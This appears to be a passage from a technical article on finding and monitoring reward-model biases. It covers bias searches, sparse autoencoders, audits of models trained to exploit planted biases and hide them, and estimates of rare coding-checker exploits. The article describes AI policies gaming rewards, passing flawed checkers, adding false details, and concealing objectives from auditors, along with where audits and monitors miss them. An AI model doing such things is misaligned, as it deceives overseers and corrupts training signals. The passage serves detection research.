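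Defining the feature also took care. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A monitor that counted every creature would have raised false alarms about frogs.

### Searching for biases before training

A developer can also look for unknown biases in a reward model before any policy has exploited them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose and test candidate features. They defined a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score for an answer but makes an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to choose that answer.

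The researchers took 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice, and sampled answers to prompts on each topic from six open models. A language model read sets of answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, and suggested features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. The researchers did not mention biases in its instructions, to avoid prompting it to list the famous ones. Other language models then edited answers to add each feature. The researchers kept the most promising features, asked for variations on them and repeated the test.

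The variations found things that the first round had not. In one set of prompts about politics, a single answer happened to contain a typo, which led the search to an odd preference in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model:

| Round | Feature added | Change in reward | Judge prefers the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
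| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A search that tests hundreds of features will produce some false positives. The researchers therefore retested the features that passed, using held-out prompts and rewriters from three companies, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. If ten features reach this stage, each needs an uncorrected p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. After a manual check, 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics remained. Ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on a final test set.

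One candidate was a brief, uncited quotation from a named official, in answers about events that never happened. This led the researchers to test a broader feature, false but plausible details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the edited answer only 15.6% of the time. A search may therefore find one special case of a bias, and a monitor built for that case alone would miss the others.

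To save money, the researchers usually compared each edited answer with the original instead of rewriting it twice. Unrequested edits could therefore have affected some results, although using three rewriters makes this less likely.

They also tested what the search would miss by adding a known bias to a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure". The language model often proposed the right feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature. This makes new exploits harder to find, since they may be almost absent from ordinary answers. Running the search again on answers from the policy in training should help, since an exploit becomes more common as training rewards it.

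Conversely, the policy may never learn some of the biases that a search finds. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.41 points multiplies the odds of an answer by about 60. If the starting policy puts three spaces between words in one answer in a million, the trained policy would do so in about 60 in a million. A bias towards false details is a greater concern because language models already write false details.

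Other searches start from different evidence. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, filtered them with counterfactual tests and found six likely exploits. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model itself to steer the search towards answers it scores wrongly. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference labels in RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, and recovered the known biases towards length and formatting without being told to look for them. But none of its 95 candidate features was significant in the part of the set that tests precise instruction following. These labels may have no surface bias, or they may have one that the method's features cannot express.

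### Features inside the reward model

Searches that read text may miss a bias that is hard to describe. A *sparse autoencoder* offers another route, by breaking a model's activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. If $h$ is an activation vector, $f$ the feature values and $\hat h(f)$ the vector rebuilt from them, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h(f)\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

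The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as bullet points or an apology. A developer could look for features that raise the reward and read the answers that activate them.

Searching a reward model's features has so far worked better for biases that researchers can already name. *SteerRM* (2026) compares pairs of answers that differ in format, finds the features that respond to the difference and suppresses them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found a pattern of features that marks unstable preferences, and suggests, but does not test, monitoring such features while a policy trains. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for undesirable features that raised the reward. Their first attempts were less fruitful than their text-based search, but they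 think the approach deserves more study.

### Audits of a model with planted biases

It is hard to know how many of a real policy's exploits a search has missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the exploits themselves. They trained a language model to exploit biases of reward models and to conceal this, then had four human teams investigate it.

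Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as preferences for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of these biases, holding out five. The model also came to exploit the five held-out biases more. A policy that has read about a scorer's biases may therefore exploit some that training never rewarded, and a list based only on rewarded features would miss them.

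Asking the model about its behaviour was an unreliable way to find the exploits. In the original study, prompting the model to write about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, after the model was trained against such questions, the rate was close to zero. A sparse autoencoder feature was a better lead. It was active where the model recommended films, added decimals or exploited other biases, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues don't know whether it would have helped an auditor who was not already aware of the biases. The invented documents may also have given the model an unusually unified idea of "reward-model biases", which a policy that drifts into flattery might lack.

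Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the original task to a language model agent that could inspect the audited model's internals and search its training data by meaning. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Access to the internals and the search tool were both essential to success. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on new cases.

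Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got different results for the tools in a broader test, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including flattery. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour about 37% of the time. Success rose above 50% when a second language model wrote varied prompts for the agent, while sparse autoencoders usually helped less. Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every answer. The agents often missed behaviours that appeared only in certain contexts, and they would probably often miss an exploit that affects one type of prompt too.

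In these success rates, an audit counts as successful if any of up to ten guesses is right. A developer using such an agent might therefore have to rule out nine wrong guesses with counterfactual pairs. That is manageable for one audit but could be a lot of work if repeated at every checkpoint.

### Estimating an exploit while it is rare

Once a developer has examples of an exploit, they can try to detect it before it becomes common. If a policy uses an exploit once in 250,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. In 2026, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested a way around this on coding problems with flawed checkers. Their method combines *importance sampling*, which samples from a distribution where the event is common and corrects for the difference, with what they call *reasoning interpolation*:

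1. Fine-tune a copy of the policy, the donor, on examples of the exploit that contain no reasoning.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers, and keep the opening words of its reasoning when it exploits the checker.
3. Start the policy's reasoning with these words and let it continue.
4. Weight each resulting exploit by how likely the policy was to write that opening unaided.

For $m$ attempts, with $E_i = 1$ if attempt $i$ is an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

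$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

where $p(z_i)$ and $q(z_i)$ are the probabilities of opening $z_i$ under the policy and the donor. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening half the time and the policy writes it once in 100,000 answers. The weight is then 0.00002. If 20 of 100 attempts use this opening and end in an exploit, the estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.00002, or four in a million.

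The estimate will be too low if the policy usually reaches the exploit in ways that the donor rarely writes. This happened early in the experiment:

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | About 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% | About 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | About 90,000 times too low |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | About 5 times too low |
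| 76 | 35% | 140% | About 4 times too high |

The impossible 140% shows how noisy the method is even when exploits are common. The early errors arose partly because most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no words such as "exploit" or "cheat" in their reasoning, whereas the donor's openings pointed towards cheating from the start.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. The researchers used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the policy would later use each type of exploit in more than 10% of its answers. The AUROC was 0.90 at the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 at the later one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the donor, wrote the openings, the AUROC at the later cutoff was only 0.52.

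But this was an easy test with only 16 cases. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mainly had to identify which model the researchers had trained to cheat. They had also trained it with ordinary fine-tuning on exploits, not reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes earlier experiments in which Qwen models learned to cheat only very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

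The donor also needs examples of the exploit, so the method can't discover one that nobody has thought of. It could give early warning of an exploit that a bias search has found in the reward model but that the policy rarely uses. It is uncertain whether the method would work for preference exploits, because a policy may start adding false details without reasoning about what the scorer rewards, much like the accidental exploits that the estimates missed here.

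### The cost of a longer list

The list of features to monitor grows as searches and incidents reveal more exploits. *One Bias After Another*, which tested five strong reward models for known biases, also found new biases involving the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. Each added monitor raises the combined false alarm rate. With 30 monitors, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at any checkpoint, a run with 20 checkpoints would have false alarms at about five of them. If investigating each of those checkpoints takes 500 blind comparisons, the false alarms would waste about 2,500 comparisons.

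The developer can set stricter thresholds, but the monitors then react later. If the measurements are normally distributed, keeping the combined false-alarm rate at 5% per checkpoint requires a feature to rise by 2.9 standard errors, instead of 2.3, before it triggers an alarm. Larger samples can make up for this but take more computing.

Some monitors will also stop being useful. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested Skywork-V2-8B for seven formatting biases, they found only one, bold text, on a broad mix of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, the model also strongly favoured lists. A developer with monitors built for older reward models might therefore switch off several of the formatting monitors and run the one for lists only on how-to requests.

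Each monitor therefore needs a review date. At the review, the developer can rescore the feature's counterfactual pairs, as they would after changing the reward model, and check how often the policy uses the feature. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes a similar approach to correcting reward models, ranking a fixed set of features by their influence on the scores for each new dataset and correcting only the relevant ones. A developer could use the same ranking to help decide which monitors should raise alarms.

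A feature's small effect on the reward is not enough reason to retire its monitor, since goblins became more common in GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality. The developer should also wait until the policy's use of the feature has returned to its baseline. Even then, the developer could keep recording a word count with its alarm switched off, which takes almost no compute and would show if the habit came back. A monitor that needs a language model to label thousands of answers takes more compute, so the developer might run it only at reviews.
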